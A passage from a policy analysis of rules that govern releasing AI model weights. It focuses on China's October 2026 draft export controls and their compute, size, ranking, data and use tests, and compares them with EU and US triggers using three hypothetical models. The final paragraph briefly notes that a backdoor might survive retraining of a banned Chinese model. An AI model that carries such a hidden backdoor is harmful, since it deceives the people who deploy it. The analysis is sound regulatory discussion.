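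Tying the evaluation to something laboratories want is a good idea, since it could give an outside assessor influence over open releases without a general licensing law. But the schedule could undermine it. Evaluators would be under pressure to approve a model that customers were already expecting, much as Z.AI's fixed date left little room for a bad result. The institute describes the target as narrow because the models must be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and unlikely to expose the laboratories' intellectual property. In cybersecurity it may be impossible to meet all these conditions, because a model that outperformed GLM-5.3 might well fail the evaluation.

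### China's draft export controls

China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, has now made the most far-reaching proposal. On 16 October 2026 its ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export is prohibited or restricted. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), 14 of the additions would be prohibited and 26 restricted, meaning that companies would need a licence to export them. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts 23 AI technologies among the 40, six prohibited and 17 restricted.

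For the core technology of large models, the firm describes three alternative tests. A model qualifies if any one of these is true:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It meets a standard for being among the world's leading models, which press reports describe as a top-ten ranking.

Core technology includes the weights, important intermediate versions saved during training, source code, architecture designs, and methods for faster training and inference. A company could therefore need a licence to send an architecture design abroad even if the weights stayed in China.

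Other entries concern training data. A model trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" could not be exported. Exporting one trained on "important data" would require a licence, unless the data were lawfully public, or made up no more than 0.1% of the total and met further safety conditions. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes controls that would cover only models meeting both the data test and the size or ranking test. The law firm and Shivam both treat the tests as separate, which would cover many more models.

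Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion weights, meets the size test regardless of how much computing its training used. The Straits Times also names Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, and reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Size is easy to verify, because anyone can count the weights in a published file, but it is a crude measure of danger. A developer could stay below two trillion weights by training a smaller model for longer, though that model might still meet the ranking test. The ranking test is hard to plan for, because a model's position depends on what competitors release. The rankings reportedly cover usage and safety as well as performance, so a model could in principle need a licence because it ranked highly for safety.

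Some entries depend instead on what the technology is used for. The draft would prohibit exporting certain technology for AI-assisted cyberattacks and for generating malicious code. Technology for finding vulnerabilities, which defenders also need, would require a licence if it met the relevant technical conditions.

### Why weights count and hosted access does not

The proposal excludes APIs, websites, apps and online software services, so foreign customers could go on using Chinese models through them, according to RTTNews' *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech Rivalry* (2026). This fits the catalogue's purpose of controlling technology transfer, because customers of a hosted service receive answers while the weights, which are the technology itself, stay with the provider.

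The commerce ministry says it wants to ensure "the safety and controllability" of the technology and to prevent non-state actors from using it to attack critical infrastructure. These aims also fit the distinction, because a provider can watch for such attacks on its own service and close the accounts involved. The rule would also protect Chinese companies' revenue, since foreigners who could no longer download a model might pay to use it.

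Installing a qualifying model on servers abroad would count as an export. The Chinese provider could get a licence automatically if it owned the servers, but might have to go through the ordinary process if they belonged to an American cloud company.

Open-source releases don't fit clearly into either of these cases. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, so people abroad could keep the models they have downloaded. But a new model is not in the public domain until its developer publishes it, and publishing it makes it available abroad. The ministry's answer is automatic licensing, which a spokesperson described as "immediate clearance upon filing". Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says it is unclear what this would mean in practice.

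If clearance is immediate, the rule would barely delay an open release and would not keep a dangerous model from the non-state actors the ministry worries about. If officials can refuse or delay clearance, they could stop any leading Chinese developer from publishing its weights. Either way, the government would know about each covered release in advance.

One part of the announcement already applies. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and to register exports they had begun but not finished. Registration covers the sale of a technology abroad, a change to foreign ownership or control, and the licensing of domestic technology for use abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example. An open licence lets people everywhere use the weights, so a Chinese developer planning to publish a covered model should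 assume that it has to register first. The firm warns that the proposed relief for open source is not yet in effect, so the developer should not rely on it. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration system, and thinks the government is using this one to gather information before it decides what to license.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the list as a draft and the registration duty as binding. Registration will remain mandatory until the revised catalogue takes effect, and the ministries could change the thresholds before then.

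Before the draft appeared, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to talk about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Webster, who discusses that report, suggests watching for developers that once published their best models but start keeping them closed, a change that would be easier to see than a refused licence.

### What triggers each set of rules

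| Rules | What brings a model or release within them | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | In force |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force in California, and from 1 January 2027 in the others |
| SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, with release forbidden if the risk was unreasonable | Vetoed in 2024 |
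| US export rule of January 2025 | Exporting unpublished weights above 10²⁶ operations | Rescission announced in May 2025 |
| Reported US bans | Chinese origin and a security concern about the particular model | Reported plan |
| China's export controls | Transferring a model abroad that meets a test of computing, size, ranking, training data or use | Draft, with registration already required |

Three hypothetical models show how differently these tests work. Model A has 3 trillion weights, uses 100 billion of them for each token and was trained on 40 trillion tokens. Model B has 400 billion weights, uses all of them for each token and was trained on 50 trillion tokens. Model C has 30 billion weights, also uses all of them for each token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its developer then used little extra computing power to train it to be exceptionally good at attacking software.

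| Model | Training operations | EU systemic-risk duties | Three US states | China's draft, if the developer is Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | Yes, because of its size |
| B | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes, because of its computing |
| C | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | Only if the Commission designates it | No | Possibly, because of its ranking or use |

Model C may be the most dangerous to publish, yet the fewest duties clearly apply to its developer. Computing power is a convenient trigger for legal duties because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and it exempts small projects. But it is a poor substitute for testing what a model can do. SB 1047 came closest to combining the two, using computing power to determine which developers had to test their models and risk to determine whether they could release them. A lower computing threshold, or a second threshold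 based on measured cyber or biological ability, would have brought more models like C under the bill.

A model's nationality is hard to define. According to the Manhattan Institute, developers have built some of the largest American open releases of 2026 on Chinese models. If the United States bans a Chinese model, it will have to say whether the ban also covers an American company's fine-tuned version, and how much retraining would make that version American. A backdoor might survive the retraining, so a new owner and a new name should not be enough to exempt a model from the ban. China, for its part, cannot control the versions foreigners make once they have the weights.
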